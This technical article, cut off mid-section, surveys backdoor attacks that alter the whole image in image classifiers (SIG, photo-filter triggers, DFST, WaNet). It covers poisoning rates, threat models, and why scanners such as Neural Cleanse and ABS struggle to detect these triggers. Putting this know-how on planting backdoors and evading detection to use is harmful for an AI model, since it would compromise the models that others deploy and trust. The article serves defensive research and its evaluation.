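# Backdoor attacks that alter the whole image: SIG, filter, DFST and WaNet

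## Backdoors in image classifiers and triggers that cover the whole image

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Its makers train it on thousands of labelled pictures, adjusting its weights until its answers agree with the labels. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into the model so that it returns a label the attacker chose when a picture contains a particular change, called the trigger. The model classifies pictures without the trigger about as well as an honestly trained model would.

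The first demonstrations date from 2017. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They copied some of the training images, brightened a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies a false label and trained an ordinary network on the originals and copies together. That corner is dark in every genuine image, so the trigger could not appear by accident. They repeated the attack for all 90 pairs of true and false labels. The error on unmarked digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to give the false label on at most 0.09% of the marked digits.

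They then moved to American street signs, with a sticker the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The model classified more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. It made the same mistake, with 95% confidence, on a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it on it, taken near the authors' office.

Ordinary training is enough to create the backdoor, because it lowers the total error over all the images, clean and poisoned, and only the trigger predicts the false label on the poisoned copies. In the street-sign model, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons late in the network that fired only when the sticker was present. Later papers use the term "compromised neuron" for a neuron whose activation changes strongly when the trigger is present.

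A backdoor trigger can fool a classifier on many different images, but only after an attacker has planted the backdoor in the model. Adversarial examples, the better-known way to fool a classifier, work on models nobody has tampered with and rely on a tiny change that is usually computed for each image.

### The attacker's goal and how to measure it

Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, write the goal as two conditions on the classifier f:

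f(x) = y and f(B(x)) = c(y)

Here x is a clean image, y is its correct label, B applies the trigger to the image, and c maps the correct label to the one the attacker wants. The first condition keeps the model useful and therefore unsuspected. In an all-to-one attack, c is a constant, so every triggered image gets the same target label. In an all-to-all attack, c(y) = y + 1, so a triggered image of a 3 is classified as a 4.

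Nguyen and Tran credit both versions to *BadNets*, which is not quite right. *BadNets* includes the all-to-all attack, but its other attack turns one chosen digit into another and doesn't affect the remaining eight. In *DECK*, a paper on repairing models, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2022) distinguish "universal" from "label-specific" backdoors. The distinction matters for defense because a search for one change that makes a model misclassify images from every class can miss a trigger that works on only one class.

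Two numbers summarise how well an attack works. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on images without the trigger. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered images from other classes that the model assigns to the target label. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) explicitly excludes images of the target class from the ASR. This is right, because including them would give a perfect model with no backdoor an ASR of 10% on a test set with ten equal classes, where a tenth of the images already belong to the target class.

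Most of the measurements come from four image collections:

- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of everyday objects in ten classes, each only 32 by 32 pixels.
- GTSRB, a German traffic-sign benchmark, has 43 classes and about 39,000 training images, which researchers usually shrink to the same size.
- CelebA has 202,599 face photographs with forty yes-or-no attributes, three of which Nguyen and Tran combine into eight classes.
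- ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs of animals and objects, at a far higher resolution.

### Four attacks and two kinds of attacker

*BadNets* uses patch triggers, which are small fixed patterns stamped on one part of the image. People can see them, and scanners (methods for judging whether a model is backdoored without seeing any triggered input) soon became good at finding them. Four later attacks change the whole image instead. SIG, introduced in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019), adds a faint sine wave to the pixel values, which shows up as soft stripes. The filter attack applies an Instagram-style photo filter. DFST, introduced in *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2020), uses a generative network to repaint the image in a learned style,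 such as sunset lighting. WaNet warps the image slightly, using the same field of small displacements each time.

These attacks differ in the kind of attacker they assume. Guo and colleagues classify attackers by how much of the training they control. An attacker with partial control can add altered images to someone else's training data, for instance by posting them online where a careless collector might pick them up, and may or may not be able to choose their labels. An attacker with full control trains the model, choosing the data, labels, loss function and schedule, and then hands it over. This happens when a company outsources its training or a developer downloads a pretrained network.

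In SIG, Barni and colleagues assume the weaker attacker, who can alter only some of the training images of the target class, cannot change any labels, and knows nothing about the network. SIG is therefore a clean-label attack, meaning that the altered images keep their correct labels. This makes the backdoor harder to plant than in *BadNets*, where the altered images were mislabelled. When a picture of a 3 carries the label "3", the network can predict the label from the digit and rely little on the stripes. The advantage is that a person who looks through the training set finds no mislabelled pictures.

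WaNet and DFST assume the stronger attacker. In Nguyen and Tran's WaNet paper, the attacker has "total control over the training process", and the customer deploys the resulting model unchanged. For DFST, Cheng and colleagues assume the attacker has access to the model and the data and controls training. Both attacks need this much control because they add steps to the training itself. WaNet adds a noise mode, in which wrongly warped images keep their correct labels, and DFST adds detoxification, which stops the model from relying on simple features of the trigger.

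Anyone who can filter and relabel some training images, or who runs the training, can try using a photo filter as a trigger. Tao and colleagues used two ImageNet models that earlier researchers had poisoned with the Gotham and Nashville filters, which put them in the position of someone who buys a finished model.

The significance of an attack success rate (ASR) depends on the threat model. An ASR of 90% by an attacker who could alter only a few hundred correctly labelled images is a different achievement from 99% by one who controlled the whole training process. The threat model also determines which defences are available. A buyer of a finished model never sees the training set and so cannot filter it, and Nguyen and Tran set aside all training-data defences for that reason. Someone who trains a model on data from strangers can inspect the data, scan the trained model and monitor its inputs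 in use.

The poisoning rate is the share of training images that carry the trigger. It can be a share of the whole training set or of one class, and the two figures can differ greatly. In their traffic-sign experiment, Barni and colleagues used sixteen classes of about 1,000 images each and altered 20% of one class, which is roughly 200 images out of 16,000, or 1.25% of the whole set. They write α for the share of the class, while the overview by Guo and colleagues writes α for the share of the whole set.

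### What counts as a pervasive trigger

Researchers often group the four attacks together as "pervasive", or as attacks in "feature space". They do not agree on what the words mean.

Cheng and colleagues formally define a feature-space attack as one in which the difference between the triggered image and the clean image is not a constant. DFST meets this definition because a sunset style changes a beach and a bedroom in different ways. SIG does not, because it adds the same wave v to every image, so the difference is always v, apart from clipping where a pixel is already black or white. Read strictly, the definition also includes stickers, since a patch overwrites whatever was beneath it and the difference therefore depends on the image. The paper in fact counts existing pixel-space attacks as instances of feature-space attacks, so the definition excludes little. It covers whether the change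 depends on the input, but not how much of the image changes.

Tao and colleagues describe the pervasive backdoors they study as ones that "apply input-dependent perturbations on the input and cover almost the entire input area". They list SIG as pervasive, along with DFST, WaNet and the filter attack, although SIG's perturbation covers the image without depending on the input. Their classification therefore seems to be based mainly on coverage.

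A third scheme comes from Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, a paper on recovering unknown triggers from a model. They ask in which representation of the image the trigger looks simple. Let φ be a reversible transformation from pixels into some other representation. A triggered image is then

φ⁻¹((1 − m) · φ(x) + m · t)

where t is a fixed pattern and m a mask that says where, and how strongly, the pattern replaces the original content. If φ does nothing, the attack is in pixel space. Patches belong there, and so does SIG. The filter attack goes into signal space and WaNet into feature space. DFST is not among the attacks they sort, though by the logic of the scheme it would sit with WaNet.

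| Attack | Difference varies with the image, as Cheng and colleagues require | Among the pervasive attacks of Tao and colleagues | Space in *UNICORN* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Yes, read strictly | No | Pixel |
| SIG | No | Yes | Pixel |
| Filter | Yes | Yes | Signal |
| DFST | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| WaNet | Yes | Yes | Feature |

In its most useful, loose sense, a pervasive trigger is one that changes nearly every pixel of the image, usually in a way that depends on the image. SIG counts as pervasive only because it covers the whole image; its change does not depend on the image. A defence that copes with SIG may well do badly against the filter attack, DFST and WaNet.

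### Neural Cleanse and the assumption of a small trigger

Coverage matters because of how the best-known scanner, *Neural Cleanse* by Wang, Yao and colleagues, works. Turning images of every other class into, say, "stop sign" takes a large change in a clean model, but if the model has a backdoor to that label, the change needed is no larger than the trigger. A defender who has the model and some clean images can therefore look for a label that is suspiciously easy to reach. The method is called trigger inversion, and it uses optimisation to search for an input change that sends many clean images to one label.

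For each label y* the method looks for a mask m and a pattern t. The mask has one value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the altered image is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · t

Where m is 1 the pattern replaces the pixel completely, and where m is 0 the pixel stays as it was. The search minimises, over the clean images,

ℓ(y*, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

The first term is the classification loss, which is low when the model assigns the altered images to y*. The second penalizes the size of the mask, measured as the sum of its values. Wang and colleagues adjust the weight λ during the search so that the model still assigns more than 99% of the altered images to y*.

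This gives one mask size per label, and the last step is to check whether any is abnormally small. The method takes the median size, then the median distance of the sizes from that median, and multiplies this distance by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation. A label's anomaly index is its mask size's distance from the median size, divided by the scaled median distance. For example, if the median size is 100 and the median distance is 15, the scaled median distance is about 22, and a label with a mask of size 40 has an index of 2.7. The method flags any label whose mask is smaller than the median and whose index is above 2.

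All six backdoored models in the original tests scored above 3, and their clean counterparts scored below 2. The threshold is not strict, though. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of untargeted labels would be flagged by chance, or 29 in a model with 1,283 labels. On a face-recognition model of that size, the method flagged 23 untargeted labels along with the backdoor's target label.

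The method relies on two inequalities. The smallest change that reaches the target label is no larger than the trigger, and the trigger is much smaller than the change needed to reach any label without a backdoor. When the trigger covers the whole image, the first inequality still holds but the second fails.

The patch in the traffic-sign test of *Neural Cleanse* was a white square of 4 by 4 pixels, with a mask size of 16, and the search recovered a mask of size 14.71. A SIG wave of 20 brightness levels (out of 255) with six cycles across a 32-pixel image, settings that Barni and colleagues use, is zero in only four columns, so it alters 896 of the 1,024 pixels. Mask values can be fractions, which helps the defender, but even on a plain mid-grey image, reproducing the stripes takes a mask of size about 100. On a real photograph, no single mask and pattern will reproduce them exactly, because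 blending changes each pixel by an amount that depends on its starting value. The blending formula cannot represent a warp, because a warp computes each pixel's new value from neighbouring pixels, which the formula does not include.

Removing the penalty on trigger size does not solve the problem. Cheng and colleagues point out that if a trigger may be as large as the image, every label has one, even in a model without a backdoor. For example, one could paste a picture of a stop sign over the whole image. Tao and colleagues note that counting altered pixels also fails, because these attacks always change nearly all of them. They instead measure how far the trigger moves the image in the internal features of a separate network, and build their repair method on that measure. *UNICORN* keeps the small mask but also searches for the transformation φ.

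Neural Cleanse can still detect a backdoor when its guarantee fails, because it only needs to find a small change that activates the backdoor, not the attacker's own trigger. Models often learn something cruder than the attacker intended. In one of the original tests, the attacker's trigger was a watermark with a mask size of 3,598, and the search found a working substitute of size 574. When Nguyen and Tran trained models on warped images in the standard way, the models learned pixel-level artefacts instead of the warp, and Neural Cleanse detected the backdoors easily. Cheng and colleagues found that a model trained on sunset-styled images had learned only a purplish tint. The extra training in noise mode and detoxification is meant to stop models from relying on these simpler features, so it hinders scanners as much as the size of the trigger does.

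### Three defences that do not look for a patch

Nguyen and Tran write that all previous defences assume the trigger is an image patch. The claim is fair for Neural Cleanse but too broad, because fine-pruning and STRIP, which they also discuss, assume nothing about the trigger's shape. Neither does spectral signatures, a method for cleaning training data. Each of these three methods relies on a different assumption, which a whole-image trigger may or may not violate.

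*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) describes a defence that runs clean images through the suspect model, deletes the neurons that respond least until clean accuracy drops past a set limit, and then briefly retrains the remaining network on clean data. The pruning assumes that a backdoor uses neurons that are inactive on clean images. The retraining is meant to counter attackers who put the normal and backdoor behaviours in the same neurons.

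*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) checks inputs while the model is in use. It blends each incoming image with many randomly drawn clean ones and measures the entropy, or randomness, of the predicted labels. The labels vary for an ordinary image, but a trigger that works on any image and survives the blending keeps forcing the same label, so low entropy suggests that the input contains a trigger.

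*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) describes a way to clean a training set. The method trains a network on the suspect data, collects its internal feature vectors for all images with a given label, and scores each image by its squared distance from the average along the direction in which those vectors vary most. It deletes the highest-scoring images, removing 1.5 times the maximum number of poisoned images expected, and retrains the network from scratch. The method requires the poisoned images to be well separated from the clean ones in feature space. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) still describes much the same score.

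Only the last of the three needs the training data. It is therefore a natural test for SIG, whose attacker tampers only with that data. The buyer of a WaNet or DFST model cannot run it, because they have only the model, some clean images and the inputs the model receives.

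## The SIG attack: a sine wave added to correctly labelled images

To plant the backdoor, the attacker adds a fixed pattern v, of the same size as the images, to a fraction α of the training images of the target class t. Once the victim has trained a network f on the data, the attacker adds v to an image x from any other class, and the attack succeeds if

f(x + v) = t

Because only images of t change, the attacker can decide after training which other classes to attack.

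### Three signals

For traffic signs, Barni and colleagues use a sine wave that runs across the columns of the image:

v(i, j) = Δ sin(2πjf / m)

i is the row, j is the column (counting from 1), m is the number of columns, f is now the number of full cycles across the image, and Δ is the strength in brightness levels. The right side of the formula does not depend on i, so every row gets the same offsets and the wave forms vertical stripes. All three colour channels get the same wave.

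In an image 32 pixels wide, with Δ = 20 and f = 6, the angle inside the sine grows by 67.5 degrees per column, so one cycle is about 5.3 pixels wide. The pixel values in the first four columns change by about 18.5, 14.1, −7.7 and −20. The next four columns change by about −7.7, 14.1, 18.5 and 0, and the eight after that repeat the first eight with the signs reversed. A mid-grey pixel of 128 becomes about 146 in the first column and 108 in the fourth.

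On MNIST's handwritten digits, the attack uses a ramp instead, v(i, j) = jΔ/m. With Δ = 30 and m = 28 columns, it adds about 1 level at the left edge and 30 at the right. The digits have a nearly uniform black background, where a network easily picks up a slow gradient. A ramp also suits this background because it only brightens pixels, whereas the negative half of a sine wave would be lost. The paper's tests confirmed that a ramp was hard to detect in the busier traffic-sign photographs.

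Barni and colleagues' third signal, a triangle, equals jΔ/m up to the middle column and (m − j)Δ/m after it, so it peaks at half of Δ. They use it to plant a second backdoor alongside the one that uses the ramp. The formula in their conference slides instead gives a signal that starts near Δ, falls to half of Δ in the middle and rises again.

### Why correct labels make the signal harder to learn

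When a poisoned image has a false label, its loss stays high until the weights respond to the trigger, but a correct label removes most of this pressure. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the labelled class. Each training step pushes that class's score up in proportion to 1 − p. Once the network recognises a 3 by its shape, p is close to 1 and the ramp can raise it only slightly. Guo and colleagues, two of whom helped to design SIG, note that methods built for mislabelled data fail on clean labels for this reason.

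The network is most likely to learn the signal early in training, while p is still low. In the supplementary material of *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of attacks and defences, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) tracked five other attacks, one of them clean-label. In all five, the loss fell faster on triggered test images than on clean ones.

Barni and colleagues want the signal to be sufficient, but not necessary, for the network to predict t. In the poisoned training set, every image with the signal belongs to t, whatever α is, but only a fraction α of the images of t have the signal. If α is very small, the signal barely affects the weights. If α is 1, the network never trains on an image of t without the signal, so it can learn that a missing signal rules out t. It then misclassifies ordinary images of t, and the owner notices.

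The first clean-label backdoor attack, from 2018, had this defect. According to Guo and colleagues, the attacker set the blue value of one pixel to zero in every training image of the target class. The resulting model could not correctly classify unaltered images of that class.

### Results on handwritten digits

The MNIST network has four convolutional layers and reaches 99% accuracy without an attack. Each digit has about 6,000 training images, so α = 0.3 means altering roughly 1,800 of them. Barni and colleagues trained with a ramp of strength 30 and tested with strengths from 30 to 80. The table gives the ASR at two of these test strengths, in percent and averaged over the other nine digits.

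| Target digit | α = 0.2, test 30 | α = 0.2, test 60 | α = 0.3, test 30 | α = 0.3, test 60 | α = 0.4, test 30 | α = 0.4, test 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77 | 91 | 71 | 88 | 85 | 96 |
| 4 | 23 | 34 | 67 | 86 | 69 | 88 |
| 7 | 28 | 45 | 49 | 77 | 70 | 86 |
| 9 | 67 | 86 | 73 | 88 | 91 | 99 |

Increasing the poisoned fraction α generally raised the ASR, but not steadily. For target 4 at strength 30, the ASR rose from 23% to 67% as α went from 0.2 to 0.3, then barely changed. For target 2, it fell by six percentage points over the same range. The paper reports one figure per setting and no spread over repeated trainings, so a difference of that size may be noise. The choice of target mattered much more at α = 0.2 than at 0.4. Clean accuracy stayed above 97% throughout, so even 0.4 was not too large. Below 0.2, the attack weakened rapidly.

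The SIG paper concludes that an attacker who keeps the labels correct must alter about ten times as many images, because attacks with false labels had succeeded with 1–4% of samples corrupted. The paper does not state what the 1–4% is a share of. If it is a share of the whole training set, most of the gap disappears, since 20–40% of one digit's images is only 2–4% of MNIST.

Another test put two backdoors in the same network by adding a ramp signal to training images of 5s and a triangle signal to those of 9s. Both worked, although the network sometimes classified images with the ramp as 9s instead of 5s.

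### Weaker results on traffic signs

For the sixteen traffic-sign classes, Barni and colleagues used LeNet-5, a small, early convolutional network that reaches about 98% accuracy on them without an attack. With the six-cycle wave of strength 20 in a fifth of the target class, these are the success rates in percent at four test strengths:

| Target sign | Test 20 | Test 30 | Test 40 | Test 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
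| Speed limit (class 1) | 73 | 81 | 79 | 83 |
| Speed limit (class 3) | 39 | 62 | 76 | 87 |
| Prohibition (class 7) | 52 | 71 | 83 | 93 |
| Danger (class 13) | 26 | 48 | 60 | 78 |

These figures are biased in the attack's favour because each one averages only the seven source classes, out of fifteen, on which it worked best. The attack could have done nearly as well on the other eight or failed completely, so an average of 73% on the best seven could mean anything from 34% to 73% over all fifteen. For the danger sign at strength 20, the range is 12% to 26%. These figures therefore can't be compared with an ordinary ASR.

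The pattern of successes also suggests that the wave rarely outweighs strong visual evidence of an image's true class. When the target was the 50 km/h sign, the attack generally worked best on the other speed-limit signs, which look much like it. Raising α did not help much. Barni and colleagues interpret the results as showing that the network learns the wave, but that in many cases only a rather strong one changes its decision. Guo and colleagues cite a later comparison in which Refool, a clean-label attack that adds simulated reflections in glass, reached a 91% success rate after poisoning a fifth of the target class, compared with 73% for SIG.

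### A stronger signal at test time

The attacker can add a faint wave to the training images and a strong one to the images submitted later, so the trainer sees only the faint version. For the danger sign, increasing the wave's strength at test time from 20 to 60 raised the attack's success rate from 26% to 78% on the same trained network.

This works because the first layer of a convolutional network computes weighted sums of pixel values, so doubling the wave doubles its contribution to those sums. Later layers are not linear, which may be why the rate for class 1 falls from 81% to 79% between strengths 30 and 40. In general, though, a stronger wave adds evidence for t while the evidence from the sign stays the same.

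Barni and colleagues do not report how often a network trained on clean data gives the target label to the same striped images. This control matters because a wave of strength 60 damages the picture, and some of the resulting errors may match the target label by chance.

Wu and colleagues found the same effect with the Blended attack, which mixes a faint cartoon picture into the whole image. A model trained with the picture at 10% opacity also responded to it at 20% or 30%, but a model trained at 30% did not respond easily to fainter versions. They present this as a departure from all existing attacks, which they say assume by default that the trigger is identical in training and testing, but SIG had dropped that assumption three years earlier.

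### What later papers call SIG

Later researchers kept SIG's formula but changed almost all the other settings. Most moved from traffic signs to CIFAR-10, although *UltraClean* (Zhao and Lao, 2023), a paper on filtering training data, kept GTSRB. *BackdoorBench* sets the strength to 40, twice what Barni and colleagues used when training on photographs, and defines the poisoning rate as a share of the whole training set. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) also uses 40, in both training and testing. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a paper proposing a rival clean-label trigger, instead tests SIG with very faint waves and very few images.

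| Work | Images | Training strength | Cycles | Share of target class | Share of whole set | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barni and colleagues | GTSRB, 16 classes | 20 | 6 | 20% | about 1.25% | 26–93%, best seven classes |
| Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 40 | 6 | 100% | 10% | 92.60% |
| Song and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 40 | 6 | 50% | 5% | 98.08% |
| Yang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 10 | not given | 0.4% | 0.04% | 0.36% |

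Each of CIFAR-10's ten classes holds a tenth of the training images, so poisoning 10% of the set with correct labels uses up 100% of the target class. Barni and colleagues warned about this case, and accuracy on clean images does fall. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer, a newer type of network, and its accuracy on clean images was 96.56% after training on clean data but 87.01% after training on SIG-poisoned data. Nine tenths of 96.56% is 86.9%, so the drop is about what would be expected if the model failed on nearly every ordinary image of the target class. The Blended attack, at the same poisoning rate but with false labels, left accuracy at 96.47%.

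Song and colleagues altered half the class and kept 94.69% clean accuracy on a smaller network. The loss of clean accuracy in *BackdoorBench* therefore seems to come from the poisoning rate rather than the sine wave. *BackdoorBench* also includes rates as low as 0.1%, and its 10% results are an extreme case rather than typical of SIG. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) altered 80% of the target class, which is closer to that extreme than to the original 20%.

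With only 20 altered images at strength 10, the attack had an ASR of 0.36%, no more than ordinary misclassification would produce. Making the wave 1.5 times stronger at test time raised the ASR only to 0.37%, because the network had never learned a backdoor for the wave to activate. Altering a large share of the class is not always enough either. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Yang and colleagues altered 520 of the target class's 1,300 images (40%) at strength 16, and SIG reached an ASR of only 0.11%.

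Other clean-label attacks compute their trigger instead of choosing it by hand. *Narcissus* (2022) describes one that needs to poison only 0.5% of the target class, or 0.05% of the training set. But Yang and colleagues measured a success rate of 0.53% for it under the limits of 20 images and strength 10. Their own trigger, which brightens and darkens alternate pixels like a chessboard, reached 95.72% under the same limits.

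Their explanation for the chessboard's success also helps to explain SIG's weakness. They score a pattern δ, scaled to lie between −1 and 1 and added at strength s, by how far it moves images relative to their natural variation:

(s²/2) · δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ

Σ is the covariance matrix of natural images, which describes how pixel values vary together. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so images vary a lot along smooth patterns and little along rapidly alternating ones. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ therefore gives rapidly alternating patterns higher scores. Under a simple model of smoothness, the chessboard scores highest, and SIG's six-cycle wave scores lower because it is much smoother. The score is also proportional to the square of the pattern's strength, so a wave of strength 10 scores a sixteenth as much as the same wave at strength 40.

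A frequency test by Wu and colleagues fits this account. On CIFAR-10 at strength 40, SIG's success rate rose from 48% with one cycle to 83% with two, 90% with three and 97% with four or five. On a second network it rose from 42% with one cycle to 99.5% with five. Clean accuracy in these runs was only about 82–85%, which suggests that Wu and colleagues also altered the whole target class, so the success rates are probably higher than a realistic attacker would get. The original paper by Barni and colleagues offers weaker evidence of the same effect. When they planted two backdoors in one traffic-sign network, the prohibition sign's three-cycle wave had a 56% success rate at test strength 40, compared with 83% for the six-cycle wave on its own. The second backdoor may account for some of that drop, but the success rate for the speed-limit sign, which kept its six cycles, did not fall.

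## The filter attack: a photo filter as the trigger

SIG adds the same numbers to every image, but a photo filter recalculates each pixel from its current colour. The same filter therefore changes each image differently. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) used filters as triggers while testing a new backdoor scanner, and wrote that they knew of no earlier study of such attacks.

The attack needs no special training procedure. The attacker poisons the data as in *BadNets*, but applies a filter instead of a patch. Liu and colleagues tested two Instagram filters: Nashville, which makes a picture yellowish and raises its contrast, and Gotham, which makes it black and white with high contrast and a bluish tint. They poisoned 1%, 9% or 50% of the training data. Averaged over these three rates, the ASR on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB was between 98.7% and 100% for every combination of network and filter.

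The paper also says that the attack does not reduce the model's accuracy. That holds on CIFAR-10, where the largest loss was 0.9 percentage points. But on GTSRB, a VGG network lost 4.6 points with the Nashville filter and 4.2 with Gotham, and a ResNet lost 3.9 with Nashville. With a yellow square patch as the trigger, the same two networks lost only 0.1 and 0.7 points. The averages include models with half their training data poisoned, which may account for some of the loss.

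Filters are convenient for an attacker because anyone with a photo app can apply one. But a user who uploads a filtered photograph can activate the backdoor by accident, a drawback that the single bright pixel in *BadNets* did not have.

### What a filter computes

The simplest filters treat each pixel on its own. If x holds a pixel's red, green and blue values, a linear colour filter computes

F(x) = Ax + b

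where A is a 3 by 3 matrix and b holds three constants. Take an invented filter that multiplies red by 1.2 and green by 1.1, and replaces blue with 0.7 times its value plus 20:

| Pixel | Before (R, G, B) | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 100, 100, 100 | 120, 110, 90 | +20, +10, −10 |
| Orange | 200, 150, 50 | 240, 165, 55 | +40, +15, +5 |
| Black | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 0, +20 |

The filter lowers the blue value of the grey pixel and raises that of the orange one. In general, the change is F(x) − x = (A − I)x + b, where I is the identity matrix, so it depends on the pixel's value unless A equals I. In SIG, A does equal I, and b varies from column to column.

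The invented filter keeps the three channels separate, while a black-and-white filter sets all three outputs to the same weighted sum of red, green and blue. A simple contrast filter stretches values away from the middle, for example with y = 128 + 1.5(x − 128), which turns 100 into 86 and 150 into 161. This is linear until the result passes 0 or 255 and is cut off. Gamma correction, another common tone adjustment, follows a curve. With y = 255 · (x/255)^0.5, a value of 64 doubles to 128, but 128 rises only to 181.

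Some filters also depend on the pixel's position. A vignette, for example, darkens a picture towards its edges, so a pixel in a corner comes out darker than one of the same colour in the centre.

Neural Cleanse works poorly even on the linear filters. Its blending formula multiplies the original pixel by 1 − m, which never exceeds 1, so no choice of mask and pattern can raise the contrast of every image as the Nashville filter does. Even when Liu and colleagues gave Neural Cleanse the full training set, it detected only 17–33% of the filter backdoors.

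### How ABS finds a backdoor

ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) is named after the practice of applying a current to part of a brain and watching the response. The scanner needs the model's weights and at least one clean image per label. It assumes that the trigger works on images of every class and that one compromised neuron is enough to raise the target label's score.

The scan starts by running a clean image through the model and recording every neuron's activation. It then varies the activation of one neuron, holds the other neurons in that layer at their recorded values, and computes the score of every output label. In an example in the paper, raising a neuron's activation from 20 to 70 increases the score for "car" from 0.1 to 1.2, and the model's prediction changes to "car".

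For networks built from the usual simple units, each score plotted against the activation is a series of straight-line segments. Computing the segments exactly took hours on a large network, so ABS samples points and adds more where neighbouring points do not lie on a straight line.

To choose candidates, ABS measures how far neuron n can lift the score of label t:

lift(n, t) = min over x of [max over v of z(t, x, v) − z(t, x)]

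Here z(t, x) is the normal score of label t on clean image x, and z(t, x, v) is the score once the neuron's activation is set to v. The minimum runs over images of the other classes. This removes neurons that raise a label's score on only some images, since a trigger has to work on all of them. ABS then ranks each neuron by the gap between its largest lift and its second largest. The gap is large for a neuron that lifts only the target label and small for one that lifts two labels by similar amounts. An ordinary neuron in one CIFAR-10 model did the latter, which suggests that it responded to a feature the two classes share.

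A neuron can rank high without being part of a backdoor, because the lift may need an activation that no real image produces. In an MNIST model, an ordinary neuron had much the same lift curve as a compromised one. The ordinary neuron's activation never rose above 1.8 on any input, which was too low to have an effect, while a triggered image raised the compromised neuron's to 10.4.

ABS therefore tries to build a trigger for each of the ten best candidates. It searches for a change from x to x′ that minimises

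w₁ · f₂ − w₂ · f₁ + w₃ · |m| − w₄ · SSIM(x, x′)

where f₁ is the candidate's activation and f₂ measures how much the other neurons in the layer change. |m| is the size of the mask, as in Neural Cleanse, and SSIM is a standard score of how similar two images look. The w's are fixed weights. An ordinary neuron shares its inputs with many others, so it is hard to activate alone. A compromised neuron responds to the trigger and can be moved more or less independently.

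The last step applies the inverted trigger to clean images that the search did not use and measures its success rate, which is the share of images the model assigns to the same label. ABS compares this rate with those of triggers inverted from 100 randomly chosen neurons in the same model, rather than with a fixed threshold. It flags the model if a candidate's rate is an outlier.

An obvious way to evade ABS is to break its assumption that one neuron is enough. Liu and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models in three ways meant to spread the backdoor over many neurons. ABS still found the backdoors, but it had to try 40 candidates per model instead of 10.

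### Inverting a filter instead of a patch

For filters, ABS keeps the search for neurons and replaces the mask and pattern with a linear rule:

x′ = T · [x, maxpool(x), minpool(x), avgpool(x)]

The three added terms are the largest, smallest and average values in a small window around each pixel. Liu and colleagues include them because many image transformations depend on such statistics. The search is now for T. For a colour image, the rule takes twelve numbers per pixel and outputs three, so a rule shared by all pixels has only 36 coefficients. As printed, the rule has no added constant, so it leaves a solid black area black and could not reproduce the last row of the table above.

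Without a mask, the similarity term has to limit how much the image changes, and the attack's success depends on that term's weight, w₄. On one type of network, inverted triggers had an average success rate of 98% with w₄ from 0.1 to 10. The rate fell to 25% at 100 and 10% at 1,000, probably because a filter visibly alters the whole picture and a strict similarity requirement rules it out.

Inverted filters reached success rates of 90–100% on every combination of dataset and network. The best inverted "triggers" for clean models reached 80% on two of the CIFAR-10 networks, a fairly narrow gap. The paper gives one clean-model figure per network and does not specify whether it came from the patch version or the filter version.

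Its comparison with Neural Cleanse also uses two different measures. The 90–100% listed for ABS on filters in the table of detection accuracy is the average success rate of the inverted triggers, while the figures for Neural Cleanse are the share of models detected. ABS was very probably much better on these filters, but these figures can't be used to work out by how much.

Liu and colleagues limited the method to filters that one layer of transformation can describe. They counted Nashville and Gotham among these filters and left more complex transformations to later work.

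### Five filters in the TrojAI competition

A larger test came from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Teams submitted scanners, and the US standards institute NIST ran them on hidden sets of models. The first image round, documented in NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, used only single-coloured polygons as triggers. The second, documented in NIST's *image-classification-aug2020*, used either polygons or one of five filters: Gotham, Nashville, Kelvin, Lomo and Toaster.

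The second round's public set had 1,104 models, half of them backdoored. Each model sorted made-up traffic signs, pasted onto photographs of roads, into 5 to 25 classes with more than 99% accuracy. Poisoned images made up 1% to 50% of the target class.

Each trigger worked on one class, two classes or all of them, which made the task harder than the one in the ABS paper. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain that the organisers often also put triggers on images of the other classes and left those labels correct, so the model learned to ignore the trigger on those classes. A scanner that searches for one filter that changes the label of every image will miss such a backdoor.

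Reese and colleagues single out filters as a challenge for scanners that look for a compact patch, but the competition scores show little sign of this. The competition scored scanners by AUC, the probability that a scanner gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one. A team led by Purdue University, which included two of the ABS authors, had an AUC of 0.91 in both the first and second rounds. The second-round score pools polygon and filter models, so it could hide a weakness on particular filters.

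The teams also knew what to look for. *BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023), a paper on analysing captured attacks, points out that the organisers gave out details of the attacks before each round. Scanners commonly had a separate search for each kind of trigger and tried them in turn. Cheng and colleagues accept this approach when the attack is known in advance, but not when nobody has seen it before.

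The third round kept the same design and added adversarial training, as NIST's *image-classification-dec2020* records. The organisers moved on to that round partly because of worries about false positives, according to TrojAI's *Round 3 is Now Live!* (2020).

### Where one linear rule breaks down

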